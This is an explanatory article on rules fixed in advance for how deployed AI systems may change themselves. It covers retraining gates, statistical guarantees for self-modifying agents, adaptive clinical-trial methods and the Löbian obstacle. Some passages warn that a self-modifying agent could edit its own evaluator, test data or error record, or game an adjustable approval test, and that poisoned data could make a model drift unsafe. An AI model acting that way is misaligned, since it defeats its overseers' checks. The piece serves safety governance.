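# Rules fixed in advance for how a deployed AI system may change itself

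## What it means to fix the rules of change in advance

Many AI systems keep changing after their release. Developers retrain them on new data, some systems store what their users tell them, and some software agents rewrite their own instructions and tools. A pre-committed rule of change is written before any of these changes exist and determines which of them may take effect and on what evidence. American regulators proposed such rules for medical software in 2019, statisticians soon developed versions that borrow from clinical trials, and since 2025 researchers have applied similar methods to agents that modify themselves. The hope is that a guarantee given for one version of a system will still hold for later versions.

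A hospital laboratory in Sichuan, China, has written a rule of this kind for a diagnostic model. The model reads mass spectra of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and estimates whether a strain resists carbapenems, an important class of antibiotics. The usual test takes 48 to 72 hours. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability*, trained the model on 1,766 bacterial samples from 2024 and 2025 and tested it on 633 samples from 2026. It reached an AUC of 0.833, which means that, given one resistant and one susceptible sample, it ranks the resistant one higher about 83% of the time. The laboratory is to retrain the model with new samples added every six months, and immediately if monitoring shows performance below preset targets. The new version replaces the old one only if its AUC on data from a recent held-out period is at least as high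 as the old version's.

Ten rounds of this take about five years; with monthly retraining they would take less than one. By then the training data, the tuned settings and the calibration step have all changed ten times. The AUC of 0.833 was measured for one frozen model on one year's bacteria, and only a chain of ten comparisons connects it to the tenth successor, a different model facing different bacteria. The chain therefore needs evaluating, and its weak point is that the laboratory's rule makes no allowance for luck. Only 75 of the 2026 samples were resistant, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.776 to 0.885. Comparing two versions on the same samples is less noisy than that interval suggests, but a slightly worse version will still sometimes score higher by luck.

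Never changing the model would avoid the problem, but its predictions can become less accurate over time. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed five years of records from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, which admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. Without retraining, the model's predictions of the daily number of beds were off by an average of 2.73 in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. With monthly retraining, the average error over the whole period was 2.73 beds.

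### The ways a deployed system changes

The unchanged Perth model was locked, in regulators' terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the learning software it had cleared was typically locked, and that an adaptive algorithm's output for a given input may come to differ from the output the agency cleared.

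Scheduled retraining is closest to the locked case. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes retraining, which overwrites the old weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with a new fixed set, from continual learning, which accumulates changes. The system is locked between retrainings, which provides a natural time to test it. But *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that a model retrained only on the latest data can lose what it learned from older data.

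A system that learns continuously from use has no natural moment for review, so somebody has to create one by taking snapshots and testing them, or else approve the learning procedure itself. Large language models mostly do not learn this way yet. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to forgetting, and adds that a model that did could drift from safe to unsafe behaviour if malicious users fed it poisoned data or it accidentally unlearned its safety training.

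Stored memories change what a system does without changing its weights. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, describes their advantage as letting an operator correct or delete an item without retraining, but it calls a memory with no policy "uncontrolled persistence". Deleting a bad memory also doesn't undo what the system has already done because of it.

A harness is the prompts, memory, tools and code around a language model. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) separate edits to material that the system reads, such as instructions and stored experience, from edits to the tools and code that it runs. Correcting a stored note is the first kind of edit, and rewriting the function that manages notes is the second. The difference matters for testing because changing a tool can cause failures in modules that nobody edited.

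Agents that rewrite their own code are at the far end of this range. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Gödel Agent, SICA and MOSS. Gödel Agent and SICA rewrite their own logic to do better at tasks. MOSS modifies the source code of working agent software, but it waits for the user's approval and can roll an update back. In such agents, the mechanism that produces future changes may itself change. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) identifies this as the difference from ordinary continual learning, because research on continual learning typically assumes that the learning mechanism is fixed or under outside control, and a self-modifying agent can make that assumption false.

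### Proposer, candidate, incumbent and gate

All these cases follow the same scheme. A proposer, which may be a developer, a training process or the system itself, produces a candidate to replace the version now in use, the incumbent. A rule fixed in advance, the gate, compares the two. If the candidate passes, it takes over; otherwise the incumbent stays, which puts the burden of proof on the change. In the Sichuan case, the retraining procedure is the proposer and the AUC comparison is the gate.

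*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the scheme to a manufacturer who might submit a new model at the end of each month. The manufacturer may propose anything, including harmful changes, so the gate's error rates cannot depend on the proposer's competence or good faith. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies it to agents that edit their own harness. The paper compares a gate that accepts any candidate with a higher validation score, which is essentially the Sichuan rule, with a gate built on a statistical test. Averaged over three benchmarks and two language models, 45.59% of the updates that passed the simple gate were inferior to the version they replaced, compared with 2.78% for the statistical gate. Noise and the reuse of the same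 validation data every round both contribute to the simple gate's high rate.

The statistical gate uses hypothesis testing. Δ is the true difference in average score between candidate and incumbent over all the tasks that matter. A test set gives only an estimate of Δ, so the test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement we keep unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. At a gate, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is *not* acceptable. Rejecting it when it is true is a false positive, which here means a false adoption, where the system replaces its incumbent with a candidate that is not acceptable by the declared measure. Alpha, the significance level, is the highest probability of a false positive that the test permits, often 5%.

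Power is the probability that a candidate which really is better passes. It costs data. For one simple test on scores between 0 and 1, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a number n of paired test examples that is enough:

n > (2/Δ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

where β is the tolerated probability of missing a true gain of size Δ. With α at 5% and power at 80%, a gain of ten percentage points calls for about 1,800 examples and a gain of two points for about 45,000. With 633 examples, as in Sichuan, the formula promises that power only for gains of about 17 points. Sharper tests manage with fewer, but small improvements remain expensive to prove.

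No amount of data can show that a candidate is better than the incumbent if the two are equally good. A non-inferiority margin ε allows such a candidate to be approved by setting how much worse than its comparator it may be and still be acceptable. The null hypothesis becomes Δ ≤ −ε, where Δ is the candidate's performance minus the comparator's, and data can refute this even when the two are equal. Feng and colleagues apply the margin to several measures at once. A candidate must fall short by no more than the margin on each measure and improve on at least one. One of their examples is ContaCT, software that detects blocked large vessels in brain scans. It had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of true cases it caught) and a specificity of 89% (the share of scans without a blockage it correctly cleared). With a margin of five points, a successor at 83% and 91% would be acceptable, but one at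 81% and 95% would not. Successive small losses within the margin can add up, a problem that trial statisticians call bio-creep.

A non-inferiority comparison is meaningful only if the margin is written down first. Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining non-inferior to weekly retraining because the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.34), but they describe a test for a difference and name no margin. Failing to detect a difference may only mean that the data were too noisy, though the averages here were close, at 2.73 and 2.57 beds.

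### Two kinds of guarantee

A statistical guarantee limits how often the gate errs. In the strong form given by Wu and colleagues, the probability of *ever* adopting a candidate that is no improvement, over the whole life of the system, stays below a level chosen at the start, say 5%. Testing each candidate at 5% does not achieve this, because ten independent tests of worthless candidates would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one adoption. The developer instead divides a total error probability of 5% among the successive tests, a practice known as alpha spending. If each test's chance of a false adoption stays within its share regardless of earlier results, then with at least 95% probability every adoption is a true improvement and the system's score never falls.

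The guarantee does not ensure progress, since a gate that rejects every change satisfies it. It limits the chance of adopting a bad change, but not how bad that change might be. It also concerns an average, where gains on tasks an agent used to fail can hide losses on tasks it used to complete, as Cai and colleagues point out.

The guarantee covers only the declared measure. In the Perth simulation, a model retrained every three years had the same average AUC as one retrained weekly, 0.843, but more than twice the bed error, 5.86 against 2.57. A gate based on AUC alone would not have distinguished them. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a more extreme case, in which the AUC of an unchanged model rose from 0.860 on its training data to 0.875 over the following six years, while its daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some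 of that increase in error is the usual gap between training data and new data, but the AUC did not reflect any of it.

A safety guarantee instead requires the system to stay within a permitted set of behaviours, whatever else changes. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) states such a guarantee for robots that keep learning after delivery. Every proposed update to the robot must remain within an "admissible region", and an update outside it is not allowed, however much it would improve performance. For a household robot, the region might limit how hard it can grip.

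Even with such a guarantee, the robot could grow steadily clumsier without ever exceeding the ceiling. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to include when defining the region. For a language model, the forbidden outcome may be something like deceiving a user, which is hard even to define. It is also hard to show that an update stays inside the region. The original Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, was to change itself only after finding a formal proof that the change was useful. Wu and colleagues turned to statistics because such proofs are so hard to obtain for learning systems, and proofs of safe behaviour are hard to obtain for much the same reasons. Without a proof, developers can only test an update, which can show that violations are rare but not that they never happen. If a candidate passes 3,000 independent tests without one violation,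 the true violation rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence, and that assumes the tests resemble real use.

### Why the commitment has to come first

The Sichuan study shows how results can differ when a rule is fixed in advance. The model gives a probability, and the laboratory must pick a cut-off above which it reports a sample as resistant. Li and colleagues wanted at least 95% of the samples reported as susceptible to be truly susceptible. When they picked the cut-off on the 2026 samples, it met the target because it was chosen to do so. When they picked it on the older training samples and then applied it to the 2026 samples, the figure was 93.5%. A second cut-off, meant to balance the two kinds of error, caught 52 of the 75 resistant samples when they chose it afterwards and 37 when they fixed it in advance. The later choice also raised more false alarms,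 so part of that gap is due to a different trade-off. Li and colleagues label the after-the-fact figures as descriptive only. A laboratory has to choose its cut-off before it sees tomorrow's samples, so it can only get the results of a cut-off fixed in advance.

A gate involves many more such choices, including the measure, the test set, the margin and when to stop collecting data. Suppose a developer has five independent measures, tests each at 5%, and decides afterwards which one counts. A worthless candidate then passes 23% of the time, even though the stated alpha is still 5%. Wu and colleagues therefore require the operator to freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the sampling rule, and to set aside the test's share of the error total, before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted attempts also count against the total, because otherwise a developer could rerun the test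 until the candidate passed.

Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers of medical products have introduced changes that helped no patients, in order to extend patents or to leave competitors chasing a moving benchmark. A self-modifying agent can cause the same problem without such a motive, because any search that keeps whatever passes an approval test will find the weaknesses of a test whose criteria can be adjusted. Fixing the criteria in advance solves only this problem, and does not improve a poor measure.

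Whoever writes such a rule therefore has a number of questions to settle before the first candidate appears:

- Which parts of the system may change? In particular, can a candidate touch the evaluator, the test data or the record of errors already spent?
- What makes a candidate acceptable, by which measures and within what margin? And is the comparison with the incumbent, with the original release, or with every version in between?
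- How much error is tolerable over the whole series of changes, and does the limit apply to any bad adoption at all or to the share of bad ones?
- Where do fresh test data come from, and how much may the proposer learn from the results?
- What happens when the users or the data shift, perhaps because of the system itself? *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how doctors who act on a correct warning of septic shock can prevent the very event the model predicted, so that the model looks wrong.
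- Who checks that the developer followed the rule, and who may amend it? For medical devices the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, a description of future changes and of the tests they must pass, together with the device.
- If an adopted version turns out to be harmful, who can restore the old one, and how quickly?

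## How adaptive clinical trials control false positives

Medical statisticians were working out how to change a study midway without losing its statistical guarantees long before anyone retrained a deployed model. This work usually concerns confirmatory trials, which are large, late-stage trials that test whether a drug works. These trials randomly assign patients to the new treatment or to a control, such as a placebo or the standard drug, and compare the two groups' outcomes. In the traditional design, the sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) fixes the number of patients and the analysis in advance and looks at the results once, at the end. An adaptive trial has one or more interim analyses while it is still running. Depending on the results, it may stop early, enrol more patients than planned, drop a dose, focus on the patients who seem to benefit, or assign more new patients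 to one of the treatments.

A clinical trial is like a gate in which the control is the incumbent and the new treatment is the candidate. The null hypothesis is that the treatment does not work, so a false positive can put a useless drug on the market.

### The ICH E20 guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards, endorsed E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials, on 25 June 2025. The American edition, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" to the trial based on interim data from its own participants. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol lists the possible changes before the trial starts. The definition therefore excludes changes that a monitoring committee proposes after an unexpected result,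 and changes based entirely on information from outside the trial.

Five principles apply to every kind of adaptation. First, the trial has to fit into a wider development programme, so a sponsor that has never compared a proper range of doses should not use the confirmatory trial to search for the right dose. Second, the sponsor has to plan thoroughly and set out in the protocol the number and timing of interim analyses, the kind of adaptation, the expected rule for it and the final analysis. Adaptations should be few. Third, the probability of a false positive has to stay below a preset level. Fourth, estimates of the drug's effect should have little or no bias. Fifth, the trial has to keep its integrity, mostly by keeping interim results from the people who run it, since they might act differently if they knew them (operational bias).

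ICH's E20 guideline was apparently still a draft at the end of 2026. The FDA issued its edition in September 2025, labeled "Not for implementation". ICH's assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice in June 2026, and *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among the other guidelines on which working groups had reported progress. The November adoption reported in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* was of a guideline on drug stability testing.

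Industry's main complaint is that the draft requires a "clear and compelling justification" for every adaptive design, including a comparison with designs that do not adapt. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 comments on the draft, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). A group of industry statisticians found that adaptive designs seemed to take much more effort to justify than fixed ones. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, went further in its submission, published in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026): "In many cases, a non-adaptive design should be justified and challenged as well." A trial with no interim analysis may treat patients for years with a drug that the early data had already shown to be hopeless.

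The objection is strongest for trials whose only adaptation is to stop early, because statisticians can calculate their error rates exactly. The draft accepts that a carefully planned stopping rule may add little uncertainty, but still asks for the justification. That request is easier to defend for designs that change several things at once, because nobody can be sure how the changes interact. EFPIA's point also applies to software. The Perth hospital's unchanged model became much worse at predicting beds, so a developer who decides never to update a model also needs to justify that decision.

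E20 does not prescribe statistical methods. The standard methods are decades old and differ in how much a sponsor must fix in advance.

### Why repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose a treatment has no effect and the sponsor compares the two groups five times, each time after results arrive from another fifth of the patients. Each comparison gives a Z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of its random error). Any one comparison has a 5% chance of giving a Z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, so 1.96 is the threshold for a single two-sided test at the 5% level.

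If the sponsor uses a 5% significance threshold at every look and stops at the first significant result, the probability of a false positive grows with each look. It is 5% after one look, 8.3% after two, 10.7% after three, 12.6% after four, 14.2% after five and about 19% after ten. A sponsor who could keep looking indefinitely would be certain to find a "significant" effect eventually. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe published calculations of this kind in 1969.

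Five independent tests would have a higher false positive rate, the 23% already given for a developer with five measures. The looks in a trial are correlated because each one includes all the patients from the looks before it. The correlation between the Z-scores at an earlier look i and a later look j is √(i/j), which is 0.71 for the first and second looks and 0.89 for the fourth and fifth. A trial with no significant result at the fourth look will probably have none at the fifth, so the extra look adds less risk of a false positive than an independent test would.

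The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tests a candidate on hospital cases as they arrive, checks the comparison every week and adopts the candidate the first time the result is significant. Even if each weekly check is valid on its own, the repeated checks make a false positive more likely than a single check would.

### The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

One remedy is to set a stricter threshold at each look. A trial that analyses its results after each successive group of patients has a group sequential design, and its thresholds are together called its boundary. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, just high enough to bring the total false positive rate back to 5%. For five looks, that threshold is a z-score of 2.41.

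In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed starting with a very high threshold and lowering it as data accumulate. At look k of five, their threshold for the test statistic Z is 2.04·√(5/k). Multiplying Z by √(k/5) turns it into a running total of the evidence, and on that scale the threshold is 2.04 at every look. Little evidence has accumulated early in the trial, so only an extreme result can reach the threshold then.

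| Look | Share of patients | Pocock: Z needed (p-value) | O'Brien–Fleming: Z needed (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0084) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

The p-value in the table is the probability that a treatment with no effect would produce a Z-score at least that far from zero at that one look.

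Both boundaries keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%, but they require different numbers of patients. Suppose a trial with a single analysis would need 1,000 patients to have 90% power. With five analyses, Pocock's boundary needs a maximum of about 1,210 patients to keep that power, and O'Brien and Fleming's needs about 1,030. But if the drug works as well as the sponsor hoped, a trial using Pocock's boundary will stop sooner on average, after just under 700 patients compared with about 750.

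Under Pocock's boundary, a trial can fail with a final result that would count as success in a trial with a single analysis. For example, a final Z-score of 2.2 (p = 0.028) passes O'Brien and Fleming's last threshold but fails Pocock's, only because the sponsor had already analyzed the data four times. O'Brien and Fleming's strict early thresholds also suit regulators. A trial that stops early has followed fewer patients for less time, so it provides less evidence about side effects, and according to the FDA draft, rules for stopping early typically require "highly persuasive results".

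### Alpha spending

Both boundaries were calculated for a fixed number of equally spaced looks. But monitoring committees meet on calendar dates, when the trial may have 45% of its data rather than the planned 50%, and they sometimes need an extra meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the need to fix the schedule by instead fixing the rate at which the trial uses up its alpha.

Let t be the share of the planned data collected so far. The sponsor chooses a function α*(t) that starts at zero, never decreases and reaches the full alpha when t = 1. It gives the total probability of a false positive that the trial may have used by that point. At the first look, at t₁, the threshold c₁ is the one that a worthless treatment passes with probability α*(t₁). At the second look, the threshold c₂ has to satisfy

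P(Z₁ < c₁ and Z₂ ≥ c₂) = α*(t₂) − α*(t₁)

under the null hypothesis. The left side is the probability of getting past the first look without a false positive and then having one at the second. Later looks follow the same pattern. A trial can have its first false positive at only one look, so the probabilities add up, and the sum α*(t₁) + [α*(t₂) − α*(t₁)] + … comes to alpha at the end. None of this requires knowing how many looks are still to come. Each threshold depends only on the looks that have already taken place and on the current one.

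The O'Brien–Fleming-type function comes from imagining that the committee watches continuously. For a worthless treatment, the running total of evidence, Z·√t, then behaves like Brownian motion, a random walk in very small steps. If the walk reaches a fixed height b before time t, it is equally likely to be above or below b at time t, because its later steps are symmetric. The probability of reaching b by time t is therefore twice the probability of being above b at time t, or 2 − 2Φ(b/√t), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

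Trials often use a one-sided alpha of 0.025, which counts only false claims of benefit and is half of the two-sided 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.025 at t = 1 gives b = 2.241, and hence

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√t)

Lan and DeMets also gave a function that produces thresholds close to Pocock's:

α*(t) = 0.025·ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

This function has no comparable derivation. It starts at zero because ln 1 = 0, ends at 0.025 because ln e = 1, and rises quickly at first.

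| Share of data | O'Brien–Fleming-type: alpha spent | Pocock-type: alpha spent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0000005 | 0.0074 |
| 40% | 0.0004 | 0.0131 |
| 50% | 0.0015 | 0.0155 |
| 60% | 0.0038 | 0.0177 |
| 80% | 0.0122 | 0.0216 |
| 100% | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

Halfway through, the Pocock-type function has spent about ten times as much of the permitted false-positive probability as the O'Brien–Fleming-type function. Suppose the trial has one interim look at that point. Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, the trial can stop for success if the one-sided p-value is below 0.0015, and otherwise it needs a p-value below 0.0245 at the end. Under the Pocock-type function, the two thresholds are 0.0155 and 0.0139. If the committee meets when 45% of the data are in, the interim threshold under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function is 0.0008 instead of 0.0015, and the difference remains available for later.

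The final threshold of 0.0245 can be larger than the remaining alpha of 0.0235 because some of the worthless treatments that would pass at the end have already passed at the interim look, and the trial counts them only once. A developer who tests a series of different candidates, each on fresh data, has almost no such overlap to allow for, because a lucky result for one candidate doesn't make a lucky result for the next more likely. Wu and colleagues' gate therefore has to divide its error total among candidates without this allowance.

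Alpha spending lets the committee change the number and timing of its looks at the data, but not because of the results it has seen. If it schedules another look for the following week because a drug fell just short of the threshold, the false-positive calculation no longer strictly holds.

A trial with a correct error rate can still overstate a drug's effect. Suppose a trial has 90% power and one interim look, halfway through, under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function. If the drug works exactly as well as the sponsor hoped, its expected Z-score at that look is about 2.3, but the trial stops only if the score reaches 2.96. Every such trial that stops early therefore overstates the drug's effect by at least about 29%. In its draft, the FDA asks sponsors to plan estimates that correct for this. A developer who stops testing as soon as a candidate passes will overstate its improvement for the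 same reason.

### Combining evidence from separate stages

Stopping rules determine when a trial ends. Sponsors also want to change the trial itself, most often by adding patients when the interim result is promising but weak. If they then analyse all the patients together without adjusting for the change, the false positive rate can more than double, according to the FDA draft.

In 1995, Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger calculated how far a sponsor could raise the false positive rate by choosing the size of the second stage after seeing the first-stage result. In the worst case, the sponsor always picks the size that gives a worthless drug the best chance of passing. That means adding a few patients if the first result was a near miss, or so many that the early data hardly count if it was poor. The false positive rate then rises from α to α + e^(−z²/2)/4, where z is the ordinary threshold.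 With a one-sided α of 2.5% and z = 1.96, it rises to 6.2%.

Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a remedy in 1994. The sponsor analyses the two stages separately, each on its own patients, and obtains two p-values, p₁ and p₂. A formula fixed before the trial then combines them. Theirs multiplies the two and, for an overall alpha of 5%, rejects the null hypothesis if

p₁·p₂ ≤ 0.0087

For a treatment with no effect, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product p₁p₂ is at most c if p₁ is itself at most c, which has probability c, or if p₁ is larger and p₂ is at most c/p₁. Adding up the probability of the second case over all values of p₁ from c to 1 gives c·ln(1/c). The total is c + c·ln(1/c), which equals 0.05 when c = 0.0087 and 0.025 when c = 0.0038.

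Suppose a sponsor plans two stages of 100 patients each, and the first gives p₁ = 0.10. For the trial to succeed, the second stage must give a p-value of 0.087 or less. The sponsor decides that 100 patients are too few and enrols 180 in the second stage. That stage gives p₂ = 0.06, so the product of the two p-values is 0.006 and the trial succeeds, although neither stage was significant on its own. If the first stage had given p₁ = 0.5, the second would have needed a p-value of 0.017 or less.

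The enlargement does not raise the false positive rate because p₂ comes entirely from new patients. However the sponsor used what it learned from the first stage, a worthless drug still has a 6% chance of a p-value of 0.06 or less in the second stage. The sponsor does not need a rule for the enlargement, but it does need to have fixed the formula in advance and to choose the second stage's size and test before that stage's data come in.

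Other formulas work on the same principle. A common one adds the two stages' Z-scores with weights fixed at the start. Its drawback is that patients count unequally if the second stage grows. If a sponsor planned two stages of 100 patients and enrols 300 in the second, the stages keep equal weights, so each second-stage patient has only about 58% of the influence of a first-stage patient. Some statisticians object to this because a patient's outcome carries the same information whenever it arrives. But changing the weights to restore equal influence after seeing the first stage's results would bring back the inflated error rate.

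A more serious problem arises when the treatment changes between stages. If the first stage tests doses A and B and the second tests only B, a small combined p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that neither dose works, but that evidence may have come mostly from A. In 2007 the EMA took the position that rejecting such a global hypothesis might not be enough to show a convincing effect (Rerhou Rantell, Koch and Bretz, 2025, *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*). Before claiming that B works, statisticians therefore also require a test that rejects the hypothesis that B does not work. A developer who improves a candidate after the first half of a test and then combines the results from both halves has the same problem, because part of the evidence comes from the earlier version.

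### Changes that nobody planned

Under Bauer and Köhne's method, the sponsor must still commit at the start to two stages and a combination formula. Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer showed in papers from 2001 and 2004 that a sponsor can validly change a trial without having planned for any change.

Their conditional error principle uses the trial's original test. At any moment, a statistician can calculate the probability that this test would go on to reject the null hypothesis if the treatment were worthless, given the data so far. This is the conditional error. For an ordinary trial with a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, halfway through its patients, it depends on the current Z-score as follows:

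| Z-score halfway | Conditional error |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.008% |
| 0 | 0.28% |
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 22% |

The sponsor may now replace the rest of the trial with any other design, as long as the new design's probability of a false positive, given the data so far, is no higher than the conditional error. With a Z-score of 1 at the halfway point, the sponsor could triple the number of remaining patients or add three more interim analyses, if it tests the data from patients enrolled after that point at a total significance level of 3.8%.

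The conditional error is the original test's false positive rate broken down by interim result, so its average over all possible results at the halfway point is alpha. If the new design's false positive rate never exceeds the conditional error for the interim result that actually occurred, its average cannot exceed alpha either. A sponsor that changes nothing carries out its original test, with no penalty for having had the option to change it.

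Regulators may still reject an unplanned change even if the error rate remains valid. E20 excludes such changes from its scope. Whoever proposes one has usually seen the interim results, and patients who enrol afterwards may differ from those who enrolled before. The principle also controls the error rate only for the hypothesis that the original test addressed, so it does not justify switching to another outcome on which the drug happens to look better.

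For planned changes, the draft separates how to combine the evidence from how to choose the adaptation. To control false positives, the sponsor must specify in advance the criteria for early success or the rules for combining stages. The rule for choosing the adaptation is only "anticipated", and the FDA text generally recommends methods that remain valid if the committee departs from it. For example, a trial may plan to continue with the more effective of two doses. If the doses turn out equally effective and the higher one has an unexpected side effect, the committee should be free to choose the lower. Rerhou Rantell and colleagues, who belong to the group drafting E20, say the group easily agreed to prefer such methods in trials that adapt their size to the observed effect.

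Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs adaptive trials, objects that methods valid whatever the committee decides can be so conservative that the trial loses the efficiency that adapting was meant to provide. EFPIA's submission makes this objection in the same words, so the two count as one.

In the basic form of Bauer and Köhne's test, a trial can declare success after the first stage only if p₁ is 0.0087 or less. If the sponsor commits to stopping whenever p₁ is above 0.5, the trial avoids some later false positives, so the threshold for early success can rise to 0.0233. But the sponsor must then keep that commitment. If a committee sees p₁ = 0.6 and continues anyway, the trial's real false positive rate is 5.6%. ICH's draft recommends against relying on such binding rules, and that caution seems right where a committee may have good reasons to continue. The binding version is more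 attractive where software applies the rule and nobody can override it.

Developers can reject a candidate that has passed its test without raising the risk of a false adoption. For example, they might discover after the test that the candidate reveals patients' names. Rejecting it departs from the rule, but only departures that let more candidates through can raise that risk.

A developer has to fix the original test in advance. Suppose a developer has compared a candidate with the incumbent on 1,000 cases, has a Z-score of 1.8, and wants to run a larger test than planned. If the plan was a single one-sided test at 2.5% on 10,000 cases, the conditional error is 7%, and the new cases have to pass at that level. If the plan was to stop at 1,250 cases, the conditional error is 22%. Without a written plan, the developer could claim the 22% level, and nobody could tell from the data which plan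 was real.

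## Which parts may change and which must stay fixed

A written plan protects a test only if the system being tested cannot edit the plan. A rule of change therefore has to specify which parts of the system a candidate may alter before it specifies how to test the candidate. The system's design enforces these limits. For example, if candidates have no permission to write to the file that contains the test cases, nobody needs to run an experiment to check whether they will change it.

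### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine has almost no fixed parts. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Utility is a formula fixed at the start, such as the total reward over the machine's remaining life. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine switches to the new code.

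If a Gödel machine keeps its current code, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than waiting must therefore account for every rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources. The same reasoning applies to rewrites of the proof searcher, where any loss in the ability to find future improvements would count against the rewrite.

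The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility formula and how the environment may react. Some useful theorems are easy to prove from these axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is almost certainly worth the brief time the rewrite takes, whatever the exact utility.

For most changes to a learning system, it is difficult to obtain an accurate enough model of the system and its surroundings, and then to prove that the change is an improvement. Randomness is not the obstacle, since the axioms can include probabilities, as Wu and colleagues point out. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool may confuse the agent if the tool's designers optimised it for a different setup, even though it looks like an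 obvious improvement. Whether it does depends on how the underlying language model was trained. A proof would have to derive the model's response to the tool from billions of weights, and no existing theory makes that possible. A Gödel machine makes only the changes it can prove are improvements, so one built around a language model would hardly ever change.

### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that acts on proofs has trouble approving its own successor, even if its axioms about the world are perfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

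Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives the example of a machine that may perform some action only after proving a sentence A. The machine reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. To save time, it builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can now conclude that A is provable in S, but it may act only after proving A. To infer A from its provability, the machine needs the principle "if S proves A, then A is true".

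S cannot provide that principle in general. If A is the sentence "0 = 1", the principle means that S never proves 0 = 1, and so that S is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the result to every sentence A by showing that such a system can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A. Weaver's machine therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it can already determine the result.

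An agent cannot check its successor's proofs in advance, because nobody has found them yet. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that may rewrite itself only after proving that the result is at least as good as a default policy. The agent could argue that whatever the new version does will be good because it will also act only on proofs. That argument holds only if whatever the new version proves is true, which the agent cannot prove if both versions use the same formal system. It therefore cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite. The paper shows that Gödel machines have this problem too. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which a human reader may reasonably accept but the machine cannot prove.

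A system that asserts the missing principle about all its own proofs, including those that use the principle, is inconsistent and can therefore prove anything. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that somebody will press it later. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it can wait. The same argument applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

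Each version can avoid the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later system extend the previous one with the axiom that everything the previous system proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, but only on claims that some checkable condition holds at every moment, such as that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t.

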